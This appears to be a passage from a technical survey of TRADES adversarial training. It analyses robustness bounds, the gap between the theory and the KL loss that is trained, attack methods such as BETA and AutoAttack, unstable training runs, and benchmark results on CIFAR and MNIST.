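Frank's third theorem allows η* to come arbitrarily close to 1/2, as long as the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. Let h(z) be the share of attacked data with |η* − 1/2| ≤ z, and let G be the smallest concave function that is nowhere below h. With u = ψ⁻¹(D(f)/6), the bound is

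R_rob(f) − R*_rob ≤ 6u + 6·√( 2e·G(u)·ln(1/(2G(u))) ).

This form is valid for G(u) up to 1/(2e), about 0.18. Beyond that, the proof gives only an uninformative bound above 1. The printed theorem takes the smaller of the root and 1, but the root decreases again once G(u) exceeds 1/(2e), and the proof doesn't support using those smaller values as bounds. The proof uses the same three cases, with a cutoff β that depends on η*. The bound is weaker when more attacked data have η* near 1/2.

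For example, suppose two equally common classes are Gaussian on the real line, with standard deviation 1 and means 1 apart. For ε < 1/2, the optimal attack shifts each class by ε towards the other, leaving the means δ = 1 − 2ε apart. The lowest robust error is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below −δ/2. After the attack, η* equals 1/2 only at the midpoint, so the theorem applies, but no positive κ works for the linear bound. A direct calculation gives G(u) ≤ 3.19u/δ, which is tighter than Frank's estimate of 16u/δ.

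How pessimistic is the resulting bound? One way to find out is to construct a bad classifier with a low surrogate risk. Let f be −1 to the left of a strip around the midpoint and 1 to the right of it. Inside the strip, let the scores be tiny and alternate in sign at intervals shorter than ε. At ε = 0.1, a strip reaching 0.26 to each side raises the robust error from 34.5% to 44.5%, while the hinge risk is only 0.0098 above its minimum. The next table compares the excess hinge risk of such classifiers with the level at which Frank's bound rules out an excess robust error above 10 points:

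| ε | Distance δ | Lowest robust error | D(f) of a classifier 10 points above it | D(f) needed for Frank's bound to guarantee 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.345 | 0.0098 | 0.0000071 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.401 | 0.0061 | 0.0000043 |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.480 | 0.0012 | 0.0000008 |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.496 | 0.0003 | 0.0000002 |

The bound is conservative by a factor of more than a thousand in D(f), but its form is about right. Making the strip ten times narrower reduces the excess robust error about tenfold and D(f) about a hundredfold, so no bound for the hinge loss can be better than a square root on this distribution. Frank's bound is also a square root here, apart from a logarithmic factor. Without an attacker, the hinge bound is linear.

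Both columns for D(f) shrink towards zero as the distance between the original means approaches 2ε, so the weakening of the bound reflects a real loss of control. When the distance is exactly 2ε, the attacked classes coincide and η* is 1/2 everywhere. Constant predictions and all classifiers with a single cut point are then optimal, and convex losses are no longer consistent.

Moving the threshold is far more effective in this example. With any threshold slightly above or below zero, the prediction switches only once, at one edge of the strip. At ε = 0.1 the robust error falls from 44.5% to 35.0%, half a point above the minimum, and D(f)/2 predicts exactly that difference.

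### How these bounds compare with the TRADES bound

| Bound | Benchmark | Conditions | Unknown quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | R*_nat | Any distribution; calibrated φ that is at least the 0-1 loss | R*_φ and R*_nat |
| Frank, linear | R*_rob | Adversarially consistent loss, or noise condition on attacked data | inf R_φ^ε and, for other losses, κ |
| Frank, zero error | R*_rob = 0 | A perfectly robust classifier exists, at least in the limit | None |
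| Frank, general | R*_rob | Adversarial Bayes classifier unique up to degeneracy | inf R_φ^ε and the distribution of η* |
| Li and Telgarsky | R*_rob | Smooth convex loss and the best threshold | inf R_φ^ε and that threshold |

The TRADES bound needs the weakest assumptions about the distribution and has the same form for every distribution. Its weakness is that its benchmark is the natural Bayes error, so on the striped distribution, where g = 1/2, the bound never falls below 0.5. By contrast, with the ρ-margin loss, a constant score of ρ has D(f) = 0 on this distribution, and the linear bound correctly implies that this classifier is optimal.

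The difference can be large even when g = 0. In the earlier example with two well-separated intervals, the TRADES bound with the exponential loss stayed at 0.74 or more at λ = 1. Frank uses the same kind of distribution to illustrate the linear bound. The best attack leaves every point in place, so the lowest surrogate risk is the same with and without an attacker. The best scores have D(f) = 0, and the bound on their excess robust error is zero for all the usual losses.

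Even with these bounds, it is still hard to certify that a particular network is close to optimal, because D(f) contains inf R_φ^ε, which is as hard to find as R*_rob. Replacing this infimum with zero keeps the bounds valid, but they then include all the unavoidable risk, much as the TRADES bound includes g. Evaluating any bound in the table also requires finding the worst point in each ball, which practical attacks can miss.

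Frank's bounds have the advantage that, under their conditions, reducing D(f) to zero also reduces the excess robust error to zero. They apply to any classifier, including one trained with TRADES, but TRADES doesn't necessarily reduce D(f). On the four points at λ = 0.04, the minimiser of the TRADES objective has an adversarial hinge risk of 1.4, which is 0.6 above the minimum.

### From minimisers to trained networks

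These bounds assume that training has already made D(f) small, and Li and Telgarsky also prove that adversarial training can achieve this. They study ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss, for general distributions with possibly noisy labels. With enough width, enough data and suitable early stopping, the adversarial logistic risk on new data comes arbitrarily close to its minimum over all measurable functions. Choosing the best threshold for the network's output then brings the robust error close to R*_rob.

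The proof compares the trained network with an arbitrary reference network, because the lowest robust risk may be well above zero. It also uses the fact that continuous functions can get as close to the minimum risk as measurable ones.

The theorem assumes that training uses the exact worst perturbation at every step, which is generally infeasible for a neural network. It also assumes that the weights stay close to their initial values, so it covers only an early phase of training. In Li and Telgarsky's experiment, robust test error later rises while robust training error keeps falling. Still, the theorem covers training, data and the final robust error together, which no published result seems to do for TRADES.

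### A TRADES-like risk for regression

When the task is to predict a number, the TRADES penalty has a much closer relation to the adversarial risk. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, consider a predictor f̂ of an unknown regression function f and define its adversarial risk as

A(f̂) = E [ max over X′ of ( f̂(X′) − f(X) )² ].

The TRADES-like risk replaces the unknown f(X) with the observed Y in a clean term and adds a penalty without labels:

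T(f̂) = E [ ( f̂(X) − Y )² + max over X′ of ( f̂(X′) − f̂(X) )² ].

Let σ² be the average squared noise in Y, which no predictor can avoid. Peng and Yang prove that

(T(f̂) − σ²)/5 ≤ A(f̂) ≤ 2(T(f̂) − σ²).

The upper bound comes from writing f̂(X′) − f(X) as the change in the prediction plus the clean error, and using (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b². For the lower bound, A(f̂) is at least the clean squared error, since the attacker can leave X unchanged. The predictions in the ball span a range, and f(X) is at least half its width from one end, so A(f̂) is also at least a quarter of the penalty. Averaging these two lower bounds with weights 1/5 and 4/5 completes the proof.

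A predictor that minimises T therefore has an adversarial risk at most ten times the lowest possible. This bound holds for every distribution, but it doesn't establish consistency, because the lowest adversarial risk is usually positive. Even the true function f has positive adversarial risk if it varies within the balls.

Peng and Yang also determine how fast the best method can learn in the worst case. For functions of smoothness β in d dimensions, n examples and attacks of size ε, the lowest achievable adversarial risk is of order

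ε^(2·min{1, β}) + n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

The second term is the usual rate without an attacker. With two-dimensional inputs, β = 1 and 10,000 examples, it is about 0.01 if constants are ignored, so attacks smaller than about 0.1 don't change the order of the risk. Since T − σ² and A differ by at most constant factors, the same rate applies to the TRADES-like risk. Fitting polynomials in small cells attains this rate, but it is an open question whether adversarial training does too.

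The equivalence relies on squared error, where a small change in the prediction causes only a small change in the loss. In classification, a tiny change in a score near zero can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Zhang, Peng and Yang found that their local polynomial classifier therefore needs more smoothing under attack than the regression method. For smoothness 1 and ε = 0.01, the cells need to be about 0.1 wide instead of 0.01, ignoring constants.

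That paper, from November 2026, appears to be the closest recent result to a new bound for TRADES. It concerns the 0-1 form of the objective and measures error against R*_nat, so it doesn't bound the distance to R*_rob in terms of the TRADES loss. It also chooses the amount of smoothing without surrogates, by comparing the robust errors of candidate classifiers on held-out data. On a breast cancer dataset with 569 cases and three features, the method's test error averaged 6.4% over attack sizes from 0 to 0.08, compared with 6.8% for standard adversarial training and 7.0% for TRADES. Fitting polynomials in small cells is feasible with three features but not with the 3,072 features of a CIFAR-10 image.

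## From the binary theorem to the loss that is trained

In practice, TRADES training does not minimise the right side of the 2019 theorem. The loss that most later papers give for it is, for an input x with label y,

CE( p(·|x), y ) + β · max over x′ in B(x, ε) of KL( p(·|x) ‖ p(·|x′) ).

Here p(·|x) is the network's softmax output, the class probabilities it computes from its scores. CE is the cross-entropy, which for a label y is −ln p(y|x). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over classes k of p(k|x)·ln( p(k|x)/p(k|x′) ), and β is 1/λ, often 6. Like the theorem's bound, this loss adds a term for the clean input to a penalty for predictions that change at nearby inputs. But the loss differs from the bound in several ways, and each difference removes part of the guarantee.

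### Dropping ψ⁻¹ and moving λ

Zhang and colleagues begin by simplifying the binary bound to

E [ φ(Y·f(X)) + max over X′ in B(X, ε) of φ( f(X)·f(X′)/λ ) ].

According to a footnote in the paper, TRADES omits ψ⁻¹ to keep the implementation simple and relies on λ to approximate its effect. With the hinge loss, ψ⁻¹ is the identity, so the simplification changes the objective only by the constant R*_φ. For any φ that is at least the 0-1 loss, the simplified expression is still an upper bound on the robust error. However, it includes the surrogate loss that noisy labels make unavoidable, so it can stay high even for an excellent classifier.

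No fixed λ can replace ψ⁻¹ exactly, because the slope of ψ⁻¹ changes as the excess clean risk changes during training. With the exponential loss, a small increase in excess clean risk raises the theorem's bound by about 0.58 times as much when the excess is near 0.5, and by 5.7 times as much when it is near 0.015. The bound therefore gives the clean loss more weight as it approaches its minimum, whereas the simplified objective gives it the same weight throughout.

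For more than two classes, Zhang and colleagues replace φ with a multi-class loss L and move λ outside it:

E [ L(f(X), Y) + max over X′ in B(X, ε) of L(f(X), f(X′))/λ ].

Moving λ outside φ matters even with two classes. The proof of the matching lower bound depends on λ being inside φ, where a small λ makes the penalty vanish for scores that keep their sign throughout the ball and stay away from zero. That proof no longer works with λ outside, because a small λ then enlarges the penalty for every input. In the earlier example, which used the hinge loss, a score of −0.01 everywhere and λ = 0.0001, the move raises the penalty from 0 to 9,999.

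After 1/λ is moved outside φ, the upper bound still holds only if 1/λ is at least 1 (for a φ with φ(0) = 1). The penalty for an input that the attacker can only just flip must be at least 1, and it is now 1/λ.

### What cross-entropy would still guarantee

Zhang and colleagues describe the multi-class version as a heuristic. They want L to be calibrated, meaning that minimisers of the surrogate risk also minimise the 0-1 risk, and give cross-entropy as an example. In the instructions for the released code, Zhang, Yu and colleagues repeat that the theory requires a calibrated loss in the penalty. But the proof of the binary theorem uses calibration only for the natural term. The penalty must instead be at least 1 whenever the attacker can change the predicted class.

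Up to a constant, cross-entropy has this property for any number of classes. In the 2019 formula the clean output p serves as a soft label for the altered output q, so the penalty is

CE(p, q) = −Σ p_k ln q_k.

Suppose p and q have different top classes, a and b. Draw one class at random from p and another from q. The two draws match with probability Σ p_k q_k, and this is at most 1/2. For a and b, the opposite order of the probabilities makes p_a·q_a + p_b·q_b at most (q_a + q_b)/2, and every other class has p_k ≤ 1/2. Jensen's inequality then gives

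CE(p, q) ≥ −ln( Σ p_k q_k ) ≥ ln 2.

The clean loss of a misclassified input is also at least ln 2, because its true class has a probability of at most 1/2. So if 1/λ ≥ 1 and the maximum is exact, the loss printed in the 2019 paper, divided by ln 2, is an upper bound on the robust error, though a very loose one. This argument follows from the definitions, but Zhang and colleagues don't give it.

### Why the KL penalty does not bound the error

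The switch to KL loses this bound. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, write the penalty as a KL divergence, and Torchattacks, an open-source library of attacks, uses KL in its version of the TRADES attack. The two penalties differ by the entropy of the clean prediction:

CE(p, q) = Ent(p) + KL(p ‖ q), with Ent(p) = −Σ p_k ln p_k.

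The cross-entropy and KL penalties differ by the entropy of the clean prediction. This entropy doesn't depend on the altered input, so the same altered input maximises both penalties. But it changes with the network's weights, so the two penalties train the network differently, and only the cross-entropy penalty also favours confident clean predictions.

For a numerical example, suppose a network gives three classes the scores 1.0, 0.8 and 0. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.457, 0.374 and 0.168. An attack swaps the two highest scores, so the predicted class changes. The KL divergence is (0.457 − 0.374) × 0.2 ≈ 0.017. The next table compares this case with two others in which the predicted class stays the same:

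| Clean output | Altered output | Class changes? | KL | 6 × KL | CE ÷ ln 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.457, 0.374, 0.168 | 0.374, 0.457, 0.168 | Yes | 0.017 | 0.10 | 1.50 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | No | 0.421 | 2.53 | 0.77 |
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | No | 0 | 0 | 1.58 |

A bound on the 0-1 loss would have to be at least 1 in the first row, but KL is far below 1 there, even with a weight of 6. Bringing the two top scores closer together can make the divergence arbitrarily small, so no choice of β turns it into a bound. KL is also about 25 times larger in the second row, where the attack fails. Using cross-entropy instead would substantially penalize an uncertain prediction that doesn't change at all, as the third row shows.

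KL retains some information about confident predictions. With two classes and a clean probability p for the predicted one, an attack that changes the prediction produces a KL divergence of at least ln 2 + p·ln p + (1 − p)·ln(1 − p). Six times this quantity exceeds 1 once p is above about 0.78. The weighted penalty therefore counts every successful attack on a confident prediction as at least one full error, but it can undercount attacks on less confident predictions, which tend to be the easiest to attack.

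### Ten steps instead of a maximum

The theorem's penalty contains the worst input in the whole ball. Training replaces it with the result of a short search. With the settings that Zhang and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, where ε = 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, each update of the network goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of 128 images. Copy each image x and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to get a starting point x′.
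2. Compute the gradient of the penalty with respect to x′. Move every colour value of x′ by 0.007, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, and then clip x′ so that no value differs from x by more than 0.031.
3. Repeat step 2 until x′ has moved ten times.
4. Keep x′ fixed and take one gradient step on the weights, to reduce the average of the clean loss plus 1/λ times the penalty.

Without the tiny noise in step 1, the search would never start, because the penalty is at its minimum at x′ = x and its gradient there is zero. Torchattacks uses the same noise and also takes ten steps by default.

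Ten steps of 0.007 are enough to cross the ball, but they may not end at the point where the penalty is largest. The computed penalty is therefore at most the true one. Even with a loss that bounds the 0-1 error, the value computed in training could be below the robust error.

The search is necessary. Zhang and colleagues also tested an earlier regularisation method that adds random Gaussian noise to inputs instead of searching. Its network correctly classified 94.64% of clean CIFAR-10 images but only 0.15% under attack.

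### The objection to surrogate attacks

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that even a perfect search for the highest-loss point in the ball can return a point that is classified correctly when others in the ball are misclassified. An upper bound on the error is therefore a poor objective for the attacker to maximise. It is still a sensible one for the defender to minimise, because lowering the bound eventually forces the error down.

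Their example has K classes, of which the first is correct. Suppose K = 10 and the attacker can reach two outputs. Output A gives the correct class probability 0.11, one other class 0.09 and the remaining eight 0.10 each. Output B gives the correct class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51. Only B is a mistake, but the cross-entropy is −ln 0.11 = 2.21 at A and −ln 0.49 = 0.71 at B, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks A and misses the mistake.

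With two classes, this can't happen in standard adversarial training, because cross-entropy always rises as the correct class's score falls relative to the other's. It also can't happen with the binary TRADES penalty when φ is strictly decreasing, because maximizing the penalty then minimizes f(X)·f(X′), and that minimum is negative if any allowed X′ changes the sign of f.

The KL penalty lacks this protection even with two classes. Suppose the clean probability of the correct class is 0.70, and the attacker can move it to 0.49 or to 0.99. The divergence is 0.09 for the first move and 0.78 for the second. The attack maximizes the divergence, so it picks the second move and makes the network more confident in the correct class, even though the first move would have changed the prediction. Using the label would have ruled this out, but the TRADES attack doesn't use it.

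*Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) tries to avoid such failures by maximising the sum of the label's cross-entropy and the KL divergence. It describes the KL term as preventing "pseudo-attacks" that leave the order of the classes intact, but maximising the sum doesn't guarantee this. Suppose B is changed slightly, so that the wrong class gets 0.502 and the eight other classes get 0.001 each, and the clean output is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. The sum is then 3.92 at A and 1.42 at B, so the attacker still chooses A.

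Robey and colleagues also remark that the divergence term makes the TRADES objective non-calibrated. They don't prove it, but the earlier example with two classes on a single ball supports a closely related claim. The labels there are coin tosses, and the functions f_n have a score of −1/n at the centre and 1/n elsewhere. As n grows, all their predicted probabilities approach 1/2, so the clean loss tends to ln 2, the lowest possible value for a coin toss, and the divergence tends to 0. The trained loss therefore approaches its minimum for every β, while the robust error stays at 1, above its minimum of 1/2.

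The product penalty in the theorem avoided this failure with the logistic loss at λ = 1, because it pushes scores away from zero. The cross-entropy penalty also avoids it at β = 6, where a constant score of 4 gives a total of 2.56, while the total for f_n tends to 4.85. But a score of 4 means 98% confidence in one label when both are equally likely. The KL penalty allows calibrated probabilities, but in doing so it also allows scores near zero.

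### Separate objectives for attacker and defender

The remedy that Robey and colleagues propose is to give the two sides different objectives. The attacker chooses the perturbation η, with ‖η‖ ≤ ε, and the wrong class j that maximise the negative margin

f_j(x + η) − f_y(x + η),

where f_j is the network's score for class j before the softmax. This number is positive exactly when class j beats the true class. If any perturbation causes a mistake, the exact maximiser therefore causes one as well. The defender then minimises the cross-entropy at the perturbed input. Since the defender's loss is no longer what the attacker maximises, the game is not zero-sum.

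BETA (best targeted attack) runs a separate gradient search for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. Each search is approximate, so the guarantee holds for the ideal attacker and not for the algorithm. On CIFAR-10, ten steps of BETA require about nine times as many gradients as ten steps of the TRADES attack.

The new formulation doesn't solve the consistency problem either. With two classes, the cross-entropy equals ln(1 + e^M), where the negative margin M is the wrong class's logit minus the correct class's, so the perturbation that maximises M also maximises the cross-entropy. BETA training is then the same as standard adversarial training with the logistic loss, which is not adversarially consistent. Robey and colleagues leave a theoretical analysis of consistency to future work.

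They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them with, among other attacks, APGD, a form of projected gradient descent that adapts its step size. They report the checkpoint that did best on held-out data and the one from the end of training:

| Training method | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | Under APGD, best checkpoint | Under APGD, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 10 steps | 83.71% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
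| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64% | 43.34% | 41.33% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.02% | 41.44% | 41.02% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

At the best checkpoint, ten-step BETA is one point more robust than TRADES and level with standard training, with higher clean accuracy than both. Its clearer advantage is stability, since it loses almost no robustness by the end of training, while TRADES loses two points, an effect known as robust overfitting. Robey and colleagues attribute this stability to the attacker's objective. They may be right, but BETA also uses a much more intensive search at each step, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

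BETA does very well as a test of finished networks. On nine of the most robust models then available, 30 steps of BETA came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack, which runs four attacks for longer. An existing targeted attack with the same number of steps was equally strong or slightly stronger on all nine. The results are therefore better evidence for targeting each wrong class in turn than for BETA in particular.

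### The results of 2019

Zhang and colleagues tested how the weight 1/λ affects a ResNet-18, with cross-entropy as L. They trained for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 and attacked each network with 20 steps of PGD. These are seven of the ten settings:

| 1/λ | Robust accuracy | Natural accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26.53% | 91.31% |
| 0.2 | 37.71% | 89.56% |
| 0.6 | 43.37% | 87.50% |
| 1 | 44.68% | 87.01% |
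| 2 | 48.22% | 85.22% |
| 3 | 49.67% | 83.82% |
| 5 | 50.64% | 81.72% |

As the weight rises, robust accuracy improves less for each point of natural accuracy lost. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 adds 18.2 points of robust accuracy and lowers natural accuracy by 4.3. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds 6.0 points and lowers natural accuracy by 5.3. On all ten digits of MNIST, with ε = 0.1, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered natural accuracy by only a quarter of a point. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is because the task is easier.

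"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" states that its sweep over the weight 1/λ verifies its theory of the trade-off. The sweep does show that changing the weight trades accuracy against robustness, but one would expect that from almost any penalty on changing predictions, whether or not it was derived from a bound. In half of the ten settings, 1/λ is below 1, so the objective is not an upper bound on the robust error even in the binary case.

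The theorem is a proved inequality that holds for every score function, so no accuracy figure can confirm or refute it. Experiments can measure how loose the inequality is, as the binary check on MNIST did, and can show whether the heuristic loss produces robust networks. The 2019 results on robustness were strong. A larger network, WideResNet-34-10, trained with 1/λ = 6, reached 56.61% robust accuracy and 84.92% natural accuracy. Standard adversarial training, the best earlier defence in the comparison, reached 47.04% and 87.30%.

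The competition win is similar evidence. The organisers tested each defence on Tiny ImageNet with attacks from the five best entries in another track, and scored it by the average size of the smallest perturbation that fooled it. The attackers could see only the predicted labels. The TRADES entry's average was 11.41% larger than the runner-up's.

### Stronger attacks on the same network

The team published the WideResNet and invited others to attack it. Because the network has stayed the same, the falling figures measure progress in attacks only:

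| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 56.61% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 56.43% |
| APGD on cross-entropy | 55.28% |
| APGD on a targeted score ratio | 53.10% |
| AutoAttack | 53.08% |
| EWR-PGD, the best entry on the public list | 52.92% |

Running the original attack for fifty times as many steps lowered the measured robust accuracy by 0.18 percentage points, and better attacks lowered it by another 3.5. Based on the strongest attack, the network's boundary error is at least 32.0%, up from 28.3% in the original test.

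AutoAttack comes from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They identify a fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as two reasons why PGD overestimates robustness. When a network is almost certain of the true class, the gradient of the cross-entropy is nearly zero and the search stalls. Multiplying all scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, although it changes no prediction. Their alternative loss is

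−( z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ ),

where z_y is the score of the true class and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. It is positive only for a mistake, and rescaling the scores leaves it unchanged. The version in AutoAttack aims at nine wrong classes one after another. On the TRADES network it accounts for most of the improvement over PGD, which fits the objection of Robey and colleagues that the attacker's loss should track mistakes.

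TRADES held up better in this re-evaluation than many other defences. Croce and Hein tested 49 non-random models and found that the accuracy of 13 was more than 10 points lower than reported. TRADES also kept its lead over the original adversarially trained network, at 53.08% against 44.04%.

Much of that lead came from training details, though. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* compared both methods using the same architecture and weight averaging, and TRADES was ahead by only 0.3 points under AutoAttack. The larger gap of 2019 is therefore poor evidence that training on an objective derived from the bound works better than minimising the adversarial surrogate risk directly.

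### Training runs in which the attack fails

In the public attack results on MNIST, the released network kept 95.60% accuracy under a thousand steps of PGD but only 92.58% under Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. PGD has full access to the network, so it should normally lower accuracy more than a random search does. Gradient masking is a likely reason that it didn't.

Li and colleagues found a severe form of this in TRADES training. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with β = 3, changing only the random seed. Two of the runs gave these results:

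| Run | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

Anyone who judged the runs by clean accuracy and PGD would choose the unstable one, which is about half as robust. Li and colleagues then counted how often this happens, calling a run unstable if its accuracy under PGD exceeded its accuracy under Square Attack by at least 8 points. With a learning rate of 0.1 on CIFAR-100, the numbers of unstable runs out of ten were:

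| β | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A lower learning rate helped at β = 3 but not at β = 1. Training was much more stable on CIFAR-10, where one run in six was unstable at β = 1 and none were at β = 3 or 6. These experiments kept the learning rate constant, which is unusual. With a learning rate that decreased during training, all three runs at β = 1 were still unstable, averaging 28.8% accuracy under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack.

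Li and colleagues' explanation concerns the last change between the theorem and the code. The training penalty is the divergence at the point where the ten-step search ends. A network can lower this penalty by giving similar predictions throughout the ball, as intended, or by shaping the loss surface so that the search ends at a point where the divergence is small. With an exact maximum, only the first would lower the penalty.

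Several measurements support this account. Li and colleagues checked whether an attack had converged by using the loss gradient at its final point to estimate how much further the loss could rise within the ball. This estimate is near zero when the attack has converged, and it jumped when a run became unstable. In some epochs the network classified the attacked training images more accurately than the clean ones. When one unstable phase began, the gradient of the divergence term spiked while that of the cross-entropy term stayed fairly steady.

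Some runs recovered without help after an unusually large update. Li and colleagues imitate this by monitoring convergence and adding Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch when it deteriorates. They also exclude suspicious epochs when selecting a checkpoint. With the seeds that had produced unstable runs, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, which is about the level of regular runs.

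They conclude that researchers shouldn't fully trust unmodified TRADES as a multi-class baseline. That seems too broad for the common setting of β = 6, where they saw one unstable run in 30 on CIFAR-100 at this learning rate. The warning is fair for small β, and it is also a reason for some doubt about weight sweeps that rely on PGD alone.

The divergence gives little warning of such failures. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, tracked it during a related collapse, in which a network trained against a one-step attack loses its robustness to longer ones. Measures of how well successive gradients align began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies visibly separated. The TRADES divergence reacted later.

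### TRADES as a baseline in 2026

Researchers still compare new methods with TRADES, although its accuracy is far below the current record of 75.28% on CIFAR-10. *ExGrad* (2026) reports it at β = 3, 6 and 9 under one training schedule, which is fairer than using a single setting because it covers part of the trade-off. *CARD* (2026) trains small networks to imitate a larger robust one. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, its TRADES baseline reaches 82.2% clean accuracy and 49.2% under AutoAttack, compared with 84.1% and 53.1% for one version of its own method. That method also learns from a teacher network with 54.3% robust accuracy, so its advantage is weak evidence about the TRADES loss itself.

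*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adds a module to networks trained by three older methods. Without the module, and under the most damaging attack in each case, its ResNet-18 baselines have these accuracies:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 44.28% | 21.26% |
| TRADES | 46.98% | 23.05% |
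| MART | 45.88% | 22.19% |

TRADES is the most robust of the three, 1.1 points ahead of MART on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 points ahead on CIFAR-100. Its CIFAR-10 figure is 2.2 points below the one in *CARD* for the same kind of network. The AutoAttack accuracy of standard adversarial training with a WideResNet-34-10 also differs by 2.2 points between papers, from 51.8% in *ExGrad* to 54.0% in the comparison with ARoW. Differences in schedule, weight averaging and checkpoint selection can therefore matter as much as the choice of loss, and a ranking from one paper may not hold in another.

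The exact form of the divergence also matters for reasons the theorem doesn't cover. *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* modifies KL so that a component resembling a weighted squared error stays active throughout training, and adds information about whole classes to reduce the influence of atypical examples. With these changes, adversarial training set a record on RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models. Neither change brings the penalty closer to the product of scores in the 2019 bound.
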